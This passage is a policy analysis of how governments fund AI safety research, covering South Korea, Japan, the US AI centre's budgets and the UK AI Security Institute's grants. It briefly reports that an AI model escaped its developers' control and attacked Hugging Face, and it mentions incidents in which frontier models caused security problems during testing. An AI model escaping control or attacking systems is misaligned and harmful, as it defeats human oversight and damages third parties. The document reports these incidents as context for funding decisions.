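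That summer, two days before the council's legal deadline, President Yoon Suk Yeol told ministers to reconsider research spending from scratch. He blamed "cartels" that shared out grants among themselves. The council postponed its decision, and in August the government announced a budget of 21.5 trillion won for the main programmes, about 14% less than the year before. Two years later, under President Lee Jae-myung, the council approved a record total of about 35 trillion won for 2026, nearly a fifth more than in 2025. The council had much the same legal role both times, and each time it approved what the president wanted.

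South Korea also tried a more independent version in 2011, when it turned an earlier council into a standing commission with its own staff and the job of dividing up the research budget. The next president abolished the commission in 2013 and moved its work into a new science ministry.

Japan's science council, which the prime minister chairs, has moved from judging ministries' budget requests to directing some money itself. In the 2000s it graded ministries' research proposals S, A, B or C before the finance ministry settled the budget. The finance ministry did not have to follow the grades, and the council stopped giving them around 2010. In fiscal 2014 the government gave the council its own research programme, initially about ¥32.5 billion a year, to fund work that crossed ministries' boundaries.

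Three of that programme's first eleven subjects were mainly about safety: the inspection of ageing infrastructure, resilience to disasters, and cybersecurity for critical services. The infrastructure work began soon after the ceiling of a road tunnel collapsed in 2012 and killed nine people, so the accident may have mattered more than the council. The Korean totals are harder to interpret because they are broken down by fields such as AI and semiconductors, which combine safety research with everything else. A rise in AI spending therefore does not show whether the council favoured safety.

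### Is formal budget power what matters?

The case for giving an advisory body formal power over budgets depends on four assumptions: agencies neglect safety when left alone, a body that can reject their budgets can make them request more for safety, larger requests lead to more money, and the body will use its power for safety.

In 1997 the health department added money for treatment only when the office threatened to refuse certification, which supports the claim about neglect. Agencies do not always need such pressure, however. James Watson promised money for genetics ethics without it.

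The evidence on whether a reviewer can force a larger request is mixed. The health department gave way before OMB had ruled, probably because it did not want a second White House office arguing against it. The Defense Department had the stature to fight and did not give way. An AI safety body with the same power would probably have more success with NSF than with the Defense Department.

Larger requests were often cut. OMB reduced all three of the certified drug budgets that GAO examined, and Congress then raised them, adding $283 million for Customs. Congress sometimes agreed with the drug office, but the emergency money suggests it had its own reasons for increasing the budgets.

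The weakest assumption is that the body will favour safety. McCaffrey pressed for military operations and drug treatment in the same round because the strategy called for both. A certifying body enforces the strategy it is given, so a safety programme benefits only if that strategy already includes it.

The main objection to certification is that a refusal works only when the president or the budget office supports it, and the cases here mostly support this. OMB settled the Pentagon dispute at about half of what McCaffrey wanted, and a single speech by President Yoon overrode a much stronger legal process in South Korea. But much of the drug office's influence came before the refusal stage, because it saw requests early and could put a figure on what was missing. Congress could give an AI safety office both of those abilities, along with control over what agencies count as safety research,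 without the power to refuse. Agencies would probably resist that less than full certification, though the office would still need a strategy that mentioned safety and enough staff to read the budgets.

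## Testing models and asking Congress for money: the United States AI centre

In October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council published the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, which listed seven goals, including ensuring the safety and security of AI systems. The 2019 and 2023 editions kept that goal. Congress also created a commission and a committee to advise on AI, and in 2023 the Biden administration set up a technical institute to test models. Congress has since appropriated $10 million a year for the institute.

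### What the strategies and panels produced

The 2016 plan covered fairly specific subjects: explaining how a system reaches its decisions, checking that it does what its designers intended, defending it against attack, and keeping the goals of very capable systems in line with people's. But like the nanotechnology working group in 2008, the council left each agency to choose its own projects and gave no funding levels. Agencies report their AI research in the computing crosscut, which has one category for AI and none for AI safety, so the official figures don't show whether spending on the safety goal rose.

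Some of the best-known federal research on the subject began independently of the plan. DARPA invited proposals for a programme on explainable AI in August 2016, two months before the plan came out.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence made a recommendation that is much easier to check. Congress created it in the same defence act as the Solarium Commission, but none of its 15 members was a serving legislator. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. In its final report of March 2021, it asked Congress to double non-defence spending on AI research every year, from $2 billion in fiscal 2022 to $32 billion in fiscal 2026.

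Agencies outside defence spent about $1.7 billion in 2022 and $1.8 billion in 2023, when the target was $4 billion, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which compiles the crosscut's figures. In May 2024 a group of four senators led by Chuck Schumer endorsed the $32 billion again. Congress never appropriated close to that amount.

The $32 billion target was for AI in general. The commissioners also wanted more federal research on making AI secure and robust, but they did not reserve any of the money for it. Even if Congress had met the target, safety researchers would have had to compete with other AI researchers for funding.

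The National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, had a better mandate for raising the question. The law that created it, part of the defence act for fiscal 2021, required it to advise on the balance of funding across the government's AI programme and on whether the programme dealt adequately with safety. In its first report, in May 2023, the committee recommended funding NIST's work on AI. Ten months later, Congress gave NIST's new safety institute its first $10 million. By then the White House was itself asking for the money, so the committee deserves little of the credit.

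The clearest new money for safety research came from NSF. In February 2023 it announced Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million competition for research on keeping AI systems safe in conditions their designers did not foresee. The program would count as safety research even under a strict definition. Private donors advised by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, agreed to pay about half. NSF's share was about a thousandth of its annual budget. The national plan had already listed the subject for more than six years, so the donors' offer better explains the timing than the plan does.

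### Ten million dollars a year

Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside NIST. Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2024. Biden asked for nearly $50 million for 2025, but Congress passed a stopgap spending bill for the whole year, and the institute got $10 million again.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to SSTI, a non-profit that follows innovation policy, the department also changed the centre's priorities, making it industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. By late October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the president's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super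 Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the same role for it.

Congress set a maximum but no minimum for the centre's 2026 funding. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* shows that the statement accompanying the appropriations act calls for "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million for the centre, which tests the most capable models. NIST could therefore have spent less than $10 million on the centre and still complied.

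The centre also received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally pays for upgrades to agencies' computer systems. With the loan, it had about $15 million in 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly six to eight times the centre's budget, depending on whether the loan is included.

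For fiscal 2027 the administration requested an extra $16 million for the centre, which would raise its budget to about $27 million, according to the House Science Committee's briefing paper. NIST's AI work as a whole would grow from $56 million to $73 million and gain 34 posts. The same request would shrink NIST's overall budget, cutting quantum research by $28 million and biotechnology by $19 million.

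About $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign AI systems for their abilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. The other $5 million would fund research on frontier models (the most capable available) and the publication of evaluations of them, to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". Under a strict definition, most of the first sum would count as safety research, but probably little of the second.

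Legislators meanwhile proposed several other amounts.

| Proposal | Date | Yearly sum for the centre | Fate by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriations for fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 | 2024 to 2026 | up to $10 million | Enacted |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | April 2026 | about $27 million | Congress had not settled the 2027 budget |
| Representative Ted Lieu's bill | April 2026 | $10 million, for 2027 only | Not enacted |
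| Discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | June 2026 | $100 million | Not enacted |
| Obernolte's bill, as the House Science Committee approved it | June 2026 | $20 million, 2027 to 2032 | Not enacted |
| Obernolte's amendment to his own bill | June 2026 | $100 million | Withdrawn |

Every row below the president's request concerns an authorization, which would have provided no money even if it had become law. The committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill, the U.S. House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), on June 25. The bill would make the centre permanent, which would at least stop a commerce secretary from closing it.

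Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" but withdrew his amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. Two people familiar with the talks gave Transformer another reason. House rules keep a new bill from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the appropriators, which was $20 million for the centre. Both accounts can be true, but if the second is right, the centre's allies on the science committee could not have raised the figure without first persuading the appropriators.

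The appropriators have been less specific. In May 2026 the House committee approved the *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2027* (U.S. House, 2026), which would provide $1 billion for NIST's research account but names no amount for the centre. More than a quarter of that would go to projects that members had chosen. The Senate's version of November 12 was still a draft. In the accompanying statement, the Senate Appropriations Committee presents AI research at NIST and the other science agencies as a way "to enhance American competitiveness".

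For fiscal 2027, Congress has enacted only the stopgap that runs to December 11, 2026. If Congress extends it for the full year, as it did in 2025, the centre will probably get $10 million for a fourth time, and the new posts will have to wait until at least October 2027.

### What moved the figures

The $27 million request is the only increase with an obvious cause. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which gave the centre tasks including testing frontier models for national security risks and assessing Chinese ones. Agencies were drafting their fiscal 2027 requests at the time, and NIST cited the plan to justify the increase. The centre benefited from being useful to a strategy the president had already adopted, much as the drug policy office could demand money only for priorities in its own strategy. But President Biden's larger request had failed, so a president's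 support does not guarantee funding.

The centre's test results probably had less effect. By mid-2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Executive Gov, but its appropriation stayed the same over that period. The tests did not clearly influence larger decisions either. The administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, apparently only days after the centre had tested the technology. Transformer concluded that those evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a contest among senior officials, advisers and business leaders.

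Companies have steadily supported the centre, but their support has not produced an appropriation. In October 2024 more than 60 companies, universities and advocacy groups asked Congress to give the institute a legal basis before the end of the year, but Congress did not. In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation organized a letter to the House appropriators. In it, ARI (2026) and co-signers including Workday and Carnegie Mellon University asked Congress to "not only maintain these funding levels but increase them", without naming a sum. OpenAI also asked for more money for the centre, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), although companies that want a friendly government office to test them have an interest in its funding.

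Two outside groups have given more precise figures. IFP, a think tank that signed the April letter, estimated that the centre would need at least $84 million a year for the Action Plan's tasks on preparing for advances in AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger centre that would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. Both groups want a bigger centre, so their figures may be too high. Still, appropriators can question a costed list of tasks, and GAO has asked for one for years in nanotechnology and cybersecurity without getting it.

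The security incidents of 2026 are harder to judge because they came in the middle of the process. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. At a House hearing the next day, Obernolte said the attack "underscores the urgency" of the centre's work. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the OSTP director, agreed at the same hearing that the centre could use more money, mainly to recruit experts who could earn far more in industry.

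That attack cannot have prompted either the $27 million or the $100 million figure, because the administration had already made its request in April, and Obernolte and Trahan had circulated their draft on June 2. Earlier alarm about Mythos's hacking ability may have encouraged the larger figure. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that such scares had helped start the talks about strengthening the centre, and predicted more interest after the next scare.

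CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, got $650 million within three months of the SolarWinds disclosure, which suggests that money can follow an attack quickly when legislators choose to provide it. The AI centre got nothing comparable in the four months after the Hugging Face attack. In September President Trump instead asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact.

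Leadership turnover also left the centre in a poor position to use the moment, because a body that wants more money needs someone who can explain to appropriators, year after year, what it would do with it. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

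PCAST may have another chance to influence funding for safety research, because President Trump has asked it for a report on AI's risks. The council's current term ends on January 23, 2027, and presidents usually send their budget to Congress in February or later. Its members would need to name an amount for safety research almost immediately to affect the fiscal 2028 request.

### Did the Action Plan's research call produce research?

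In the Action Plan, the White House gave the centre tests to run and also called for breakthroughs in interpretability, methods for keeping AI systems under control, and robustness against attack. It recommended that DARPA lead a programme on these subjects with the centre and NSF, and that the next national AI research plan give them priority, but it attached no money.

Two months later, OSTP and OMB included the same subjects in the fiscal 2027 research memorandum, but there is little public sign that agencies asked for money to study them. The centre's requested increase is for evaluations and publication. Evaluations measure what a model can do, which is different from finding out why it does it or how to stop it. OSTP and OMB then dropped the subjects from the fiscal 2028 memorandum.

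The call is most likely to have had an effect at DARPA, which can start a programme within its existing budget and has worked on related problems for a decade, including defending machine-learning systems against deliberate deception. But that work began long before the Action Plan, so a new DARPA project on robustness would be weak evidence that the plan had changed anything.

The administration's proposal to cut NSF to about $4.0 billion also threatened university research on these subjects. NSF planned to concentrate the remaining money on AI, quantum technology and the Genesis Mission. That might have protected AI research as a whole, but interpretability would have competed with the effort to use AI in other sciences, which the White House cared about more. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that Kratsios announced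 $5 billion for that effort in July and acknowledged that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. The pledge is about 185 times the centre's requested budget.

NIST (2026) reports that it is also carrying out two Genesis Mission projects through its centres for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure. The infrastructure centre works partly on protecting essential services from cyberattack, so some of this work would count as safety research under a broad definition.

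Congress looks likely to reject most of the NSF cut. The House committee's bill would provide $7 billion and the Senate draft about $8.83 billion, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation. The Senate committee complained that the administration had ignored earlier limits on cuts to particular parts of NSF, and its draft would require NSF to announce funding opportunities on time. But NSF would decide in its spending plan whether interpretability got any of the money.

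Congress has been more willing to pay for computing power. It provided $30 million in fiscal 2026 for the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives university researchers access to computers, data and models they could not afford. The security commission had recommended such a resource in 2021. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to make the resource permanent, and Obernolte said researchers needed it to develop "safe and trustworthy AI". Safety researchers can apply for time on it, but so can researchers in other fields.

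The U.S. House's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), which Lieu drafted, takes a different approach and has attracted less attention. It would allow the centre to coordinate federal research on the reliability, security and safety of AI. The centre's role would resemble the nanotechnology working group's, but it would have its own technical staff. The bill would also require a yearly report with a summary of the centre's budget, but not a crosscut of what other agencies spend, so Congress still could not see whether the coordination shifted any funding. Lieu proposed authorizing $10 million for all of this.

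### Shaping research through tests and standards

The centre's defenders can reply that its budget is the wrong way to judge its effect on research. Companies do much of the research on AI, and they direct their work toward whatever their customers, competitors and governments measure. If the centre chooses what to measure, it may influence far more research than $27 million could fund.

The centre's first benchmark with an outside company is a fair test of this argument. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions for AI models. Scale AI, which builds such tests, published DualChem in October 2026, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the collaboration. Scale and the centre had signed a cooperative research agreement in February 2025. Under the law on these agreements, a federal laboratory may contribute staff and equipment but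 may not pay its private partner. Scale therefore had to cover its own costs, and it let the government choose the subject, chemistry.

DualChem contains 600 chemistry questions that could serve a harmless or a dangerous purpose. Experts wrote them to measure a model's "uplift", meaning how much it adds to what a novice could do alone. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average. The best answered about 67% correctly. Models that recognized a question as potentially dangerous still usually answered it, and Scale found no sign that they weighed the risk against the benefit.

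Government officials selected the subject of this safety research, which apparently cost the centre little beyond staff time. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's government relations, said the company could "easily go build this over and over again" in other fields. Scale sells evaluations and so has a commercial interest in saying this, but the offer shows how a small office can direct private effort.

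The centre also writes guidance. By late 2026 it had published practices for handling incidents during training and testing, and NIST was taking comments on a draft about measuring uplift, with a deadline of February 22, 2027. If developers adopt a common way to measure uplift, researchers will have a reason to work on reducing it, because everyone will be able to see whether they succeed. Experts from other agencies help with the centre's evaluations through an interagency task force on AI and national security.

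The main objection is that nobody has to follow the guidance or fix what the tests find. The 1976 guidelines on genetic engineering created work for safety researchers because scientists with federal grants could not do certain experiments until someone had developed a safer method. An AI company whose model fails DualChem can release it anyway. Obernolte's bill would not change this, since the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* describes the bill's testing and standards as voluntary. Lieu's bill would forbid agencies to use what companies share with the centre to regulate those companies. These terms probably make companies more willing to hand over unreleased models, but they also leave the centre with little power beyond persuasion.

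The centre's ability to persuade depends on publicity, but in June 2026 the administration told it to stop publishing its evaluations of models. Two months earlier, the administration had asked Congress for $5 million, partly to publish such evaluations. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Kratsios and the national cyber director. Senator Budd's office (2026) argued that publishing more of the centre's research would help American developers of models and benchmarks. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials also finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not release it.

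Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House has since asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this will soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money, which is plausible because the only increase the Trump administration has requested for it followed from the Action Plan. Both could easily happen, leaving the centre with a larger budget for tests whose results nobody outside government sees.

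That would leave the public dependent on evidence from the companies. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest on tests that developers run themselves or buy from firms they have chosen. This criticism applies only partly to DualChem, because the government picked the subject and Scale kept the questions private so that models could not learn the answers. But the partnership took twenty months to produce one benchmark in one field.

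Standards and tests also favour research whose results somebody can score. A chemistry benchmark suits a company that sells evaluations and a government laboratory that is good at measurement. Basic research on how models reach their decisions has no obvious test to pass and few customers, so the centre cannot expect a partner to pay for it. To support it, the centre would need money to give out, or influence with the officials who divide up the budgets of NSF and DARPA.

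## Running a grant fund: the UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute can pay universities to study how models reach their decisions, unlike the American AI centre, which has no money to give out. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), had £66 million for 2025–26, and runs its own grant programmes. But it has no say over other bodies' research money, and its own budget is small next to theirs. The government plans to spend £86 billion on research over the four years from 2026–27, according to UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*. The institute's planned share was less than 0.3%.

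The AI Security Institute also has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, and companies let it test leading models before release. Its technical staff of more than 100 includes former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees. The institute can therefore offer grant recipients computing time and advice from its own scientists as well as money.

### From £100 million to £120 million more

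The UK AI Security Institute began as a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, for which Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million in April 2023. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and ministers promised to continue its 2024–25 level of funding each year until the end of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed the money. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, argued in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) that Britain could not get the economic benefits of AI unless it reduced the risks.

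That argument made the institute part of the government's plan for growth. The June 2025 spending review provided £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, including £240 million for the institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Matt Clifford, the investor who wrote the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, had recommended that ministers support and grow the institute. Ministers continued to support it, but DSIT (2025) planned £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30, 9% less than in 2025–26, and described this as enough "to maintain current operations". Inflation would have further reduced the value of this fixed sum over the four years.

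A year later the government changed its mind. On October 24, 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, to pay for testing, research and technical standards. The Treasury did not reserve any of it for grants.

It also did not state how many years the £120 million has to last, although it did for some smaller items. The AI Economics Institute, for example, gets £23 million over three years (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package*). The most likely period for the £120 million is the three full years left in the current spending plans, 2027–28 to 2029–30. That would add £40 million a year and bring the institute's annual budget to about £100 million. Spread over two years, the money would double the annual budget to £120 million. If it all falls within the current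 plans, it raises the institute's four-year total by half, from £240 million to £360 million, whatever the yearly split. Outsiders will not be able to tell whether the institute has grown until DSIT publishes its next table of allocations.

The October 2025 plan shows what the government had meant to spend, but not why it changed its mind. Before the change, Britain got a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and a new chancellor, John Healey. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that security incidents caused by OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing had put pressure on governments to act. The institute's tests may have persuaded ministers that the danger was real, but the incidents would have been hard to ignore even without the tests.

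The rest of the package suggests that ministers were responding to threats in general. By Budget day the package came to more than £700 million, and the institute's £120 million was about a sixth of that. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) lists £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, £60 million for AI cyber defence and £40 million for a unit to detect AI agents that escape their controls. Most of this money will pay for defending people and networks, as American money did after the SolarWinds hack. In Britain, though, a body doing safety research already had a place in the budget, so the Treasury could add to its funding quickly.

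### The Alignment Project

The institute's biggest grant programme is the Alignment Project. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, even when the systems are too capable for people to check their work directly. The project opened on July 30, 2025, with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It offered grants of up to £1 million to researchers in fields from computer science to cognitive science. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and private investors were to back start-ups working on alignment.

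More partners had joined by February 2026, when the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. It also announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. The announcement came less than seven months after the launch, whereas an American committee's advice can take twenty-two months to produce any money.

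Roughly one in 13 of the fund's 800 or so applicants succeeded, close to the rate at NSF's cybersecurity programme in 2004. The low rate shows strong demand, but it doesn't measure the quality of the rejected proposals.

The average grant was about £450,000. At that rate the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, so the later money probably paid for nearly half of the 60. Without it, the institute may instead have funded the same projects with smaller grants.

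The funding may not last. In February 2026 the government promised a second round that summer. But after the first round, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* told applicants that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to run other academic grants. Universities can't build a research group on a single round, because doctoral students take three or four years to train. Scholars of genetics ethics, by contrast, could expect new funding every year.

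### How much of the money was new?

The announcements do not break down the £27 million by source. They give a value for only two partners' contributions, OpenAI's £5.6 million and AWS's credits, so any estimate of the partners' share depends on assumptions about the rest.

| Assumption | Institute's own money | Partners' share of £27 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI was the only partner to add money | £21.4 million | 21% |
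| The first £15 million was the institute's, and partners added all the rest | £15 million | 44% |
| The first £15 million also included £5 million in AWS credits | £10 million | 63% |

The middle row seems the most plausible. The first row leaves out Microsoft and the other partners the government mentioned when it announced the increase, and the last row counts the credits at full value.

Some of the partners' money would have gone to safety research anyway. The AI Security Institute's listed backers include the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund, which already existed to support this kind of work. OpenAI pays its own staff to do alignment research and might have funded outside researchers directly. Microsoft and AWS are more likely to have added new money, though computing credits cost a cloud company less than their listed price. The institute's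 own contribution came from a budget that would otherwise have paid for its internal testing and research, most of which also counts as safety research.

If half of the partners' £12 million was new to the field, the project raised total spending on safety research by about £6 million. The half is a guess, but even if all £12 million was new, the increase was well below £27 million. The project also moved money from inside government and companies to independent researchers, a change that total spending does not show.

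The Alignment Project's size is a better argument for it. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight research in 2024. The Alignment Project awarded about three times as much in one round. That allowed it to pay mathematicians and cognitive scientists who had never worked on AI safety to start, and some of them may stay in the field.

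### ARIA and the research councils

Britain has a larger safety research programme that the institute does not run. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious, risky research, announced £59 million in 2024 for Safeguarded AI. The programme aims to produce AI systems with a mathematical proof that their actions will stay within stated limits, for example when helping to run an electricity grid.

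ARIA hires programme directors from outside government and lets them choose what to fund, and the law keeps ministers almost entirely out of those choices. It had appointed David Dalrymple, who designed Safeguarded AI, by September 2023, two months before the institute opened. The institute therefore deserves little credit for the £59 million. The programme exists because an agency with its own money hired someone who wanted to spend it on safety, much as Watson's office had done for genetics ethics.

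The research councils have far more money. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030, its biggest single area of investment, according to a press release reposted by UKPOL, an archive of political documents.

| Money | Amount | Who picks the projects |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, planned budget for 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £240 million | The institute |
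| Addition of October 2026 | £120 million, period not stated | The institute |
| Alignment Project, first round | Over £27 million, partly from the institute's budget | The institute, with outside advisers |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | An ARIA programme director |
| UKRI's money for AI, 2026 to 2030 | £1.6 billion, with no figure for safety | Research councils, mostly on other researchers' advice |

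The £1.6 billion covers AI as a whole, so, like the American computing crosscut, it does not show how much goes to safety. Each percentage point of it is £4 million a year. If the institute persuaded UKRI to move four points toward safety, that would add £64 million over the period, more than twice the value of the Alignment Project.

UKRI and ARIA both joined the Alignment Project, and the head of UKRI's engineering council welcomed closer coordination with the institute. The institute has apparently begun to get other public funders to put money into its own priority without having budget power, although the amounts are not public. The obvious source of more money is the £8 billion that UKRI has set aside for government priorities. Kendall (2025), then technology secretary, told a Commons committee that this money is separate from the £14 billion for research that scientists choose out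 of curiosity. The institute works for a minister, and ministers have much more influence over the £8 billion than over the £14 billion.

### The letter to the prime minister

On November 29, 2026, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham. The next day he was due to answer questions from the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of House of Commons committees, and he read parts of the letter aloud.

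The directors told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development". They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI with no human involved, according to the transcript that Byrne (2026), one of the chairs, published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. They also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). These judgements about risk support spending more on safety research, but they do not include a sum that the Treasury could accept or refuse.

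Burnham responded in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) by calling on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said Britain would pursue an agreement when it chairs the G20 in 2027. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The government appears to have announced no money in response by early December. The £120 million cannot be a result of the letter, because the Treasury had announced it five weeks earlier.

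The letter's influence on policy is also uncertain. The prime minister's office published it about ten minutes after its account of his remarks, so officials had probably planned to use it this way. Byrne pointed out that his committee's report on AI safety, published two weeks earlier, had set out many of the same principles. Burnham also told the chairs that AI had apparently helped in a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the previous week. He may already have wanted to say all this and found the institute's letter convenient support.

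Even so, few advisory bodies can get their assessment read out by a head of government within a day. The institute has unusually close links with Downing Street. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser, and de Zoete advised Sunak on AI in 2023. PCAST had comparable access under President Obama, and its report on antibiotic resistance included a funding figure. The institute could do the same in a second letter before the next spending review, which the Treasury had planned for 2027. A costed list of the research that current safety methods need would give the new Cabinet committee a specific proposal to consider.

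### Does company money compromise the institute?

The institute tests models made by companies that also help pay for its grants. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS back the Alignment Project. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who advises the project, was on OpenAI's board when it launched. The companies also voluntarily give the institute early access to their models, so a company that disliked a finding could delay access to its next model or share less about it. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position while calls for regulation grow.

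The institute's defenders have a good case that OpenAI has little influence over the grants. Taxpayers fund the institute's staff and testing, so their salaries don't depend on OpenAI. The grant money goes to researchers outside both the institute and the companies. OpenAI's contribution became public on the same day as the first 60 grants, so it probably came too late to have much effect on which projects the institute chose. The £5.6 million is about a fifth of the fund, and the institute could have run a smaller programme without it.

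The institute's case for its independence is weaker on access to models. It needs the companies' models more than their money, and no British law requires the companies to provide them. This gives the institute an incentive to be polite, even though voluntary access is better than none and has taught it things about unreleased models that no outsider could have found out. If it softened a conclusion to keep its access, that would not appear in any budget or grant list, so outsiders have to judge its independence by how often it publishes findings that embarrass a company.

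The October 2026 package creates the same problem on a larger scale elsewhere in government. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in model credits to the new AI biosecurity laboratory, compared with £100 million from the Treasury. Unlike cash, credits tie the laboratory to particular companies' products.

A body that wants to pool money with industry can limit the damage at little expense by publishing what each partner gave, keeping partners and their directors out of grant decisions, and paying for its testing entirely from public funds. Judging by its published budget, the institute already funds its testing this way, and it could easily publish its partners' contributions.

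### Institutes elsewhere and the Singapore Consensus

Canada opened its AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, giving it roughly a tenth of the British institute's yearly budget. The money came from a C$2.4 billion AI package that the government had announced that April. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, manages C$27 million of it as a research programme. Australia announced A$29.9 million for its institute in late 2025, before the institute had started work. In both countries, as in Britain, ministers decided to spend the money and then created the body that would advise them on the risks.

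The Canadian institute has supported the Alignment Project from the start, and the Australian institute also supports it. The British institute has therefore probably drawn some foreign public money into its own programme, though neither government's share appears in the British announcements. It could do this because it already had a fund that others could join and staff to run the competition.

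The international network of AI safety institutes has achieved less. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in San Francisco in November 2024, with more than $11 million promised for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as faked videos. Governments and a private foundation were to spend the money through their own programmes, and some of it may already have been planned. Part of the American contribution was to come through USAID, the foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration dismantled in 2025. The network has no fund of its own, so a member that changes its mind can stop paying.

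The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is an attempt to agree on what research such money should fund. More than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 11 countries, including the United States and China, met in Singapore in April 2025 and published the document in May. They divided the field into assessing risks, building systems that are trustworthy from the start, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. They also identified work that rival companies and countries could share without losing an advantage, such as ways to check that a system meets agreed safety standards.

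The Singapore Consensus does not include a sum, a funder or a deadline, so no agency can be faulted for not following it, and no government appears to have cited it as the reason for a budget increase. Singapore's own institute grew out of a research centre that the government had funded with S$50 million in 2022, well before the meeting that produced the consensus. The UK AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project two months after the consensus was published. The two cover many of the same topics, probably more because they share experts than because the consensus influenced the project. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, helped write the consensus and advises the project, and the institute had already been planning its own alignment research for some time.
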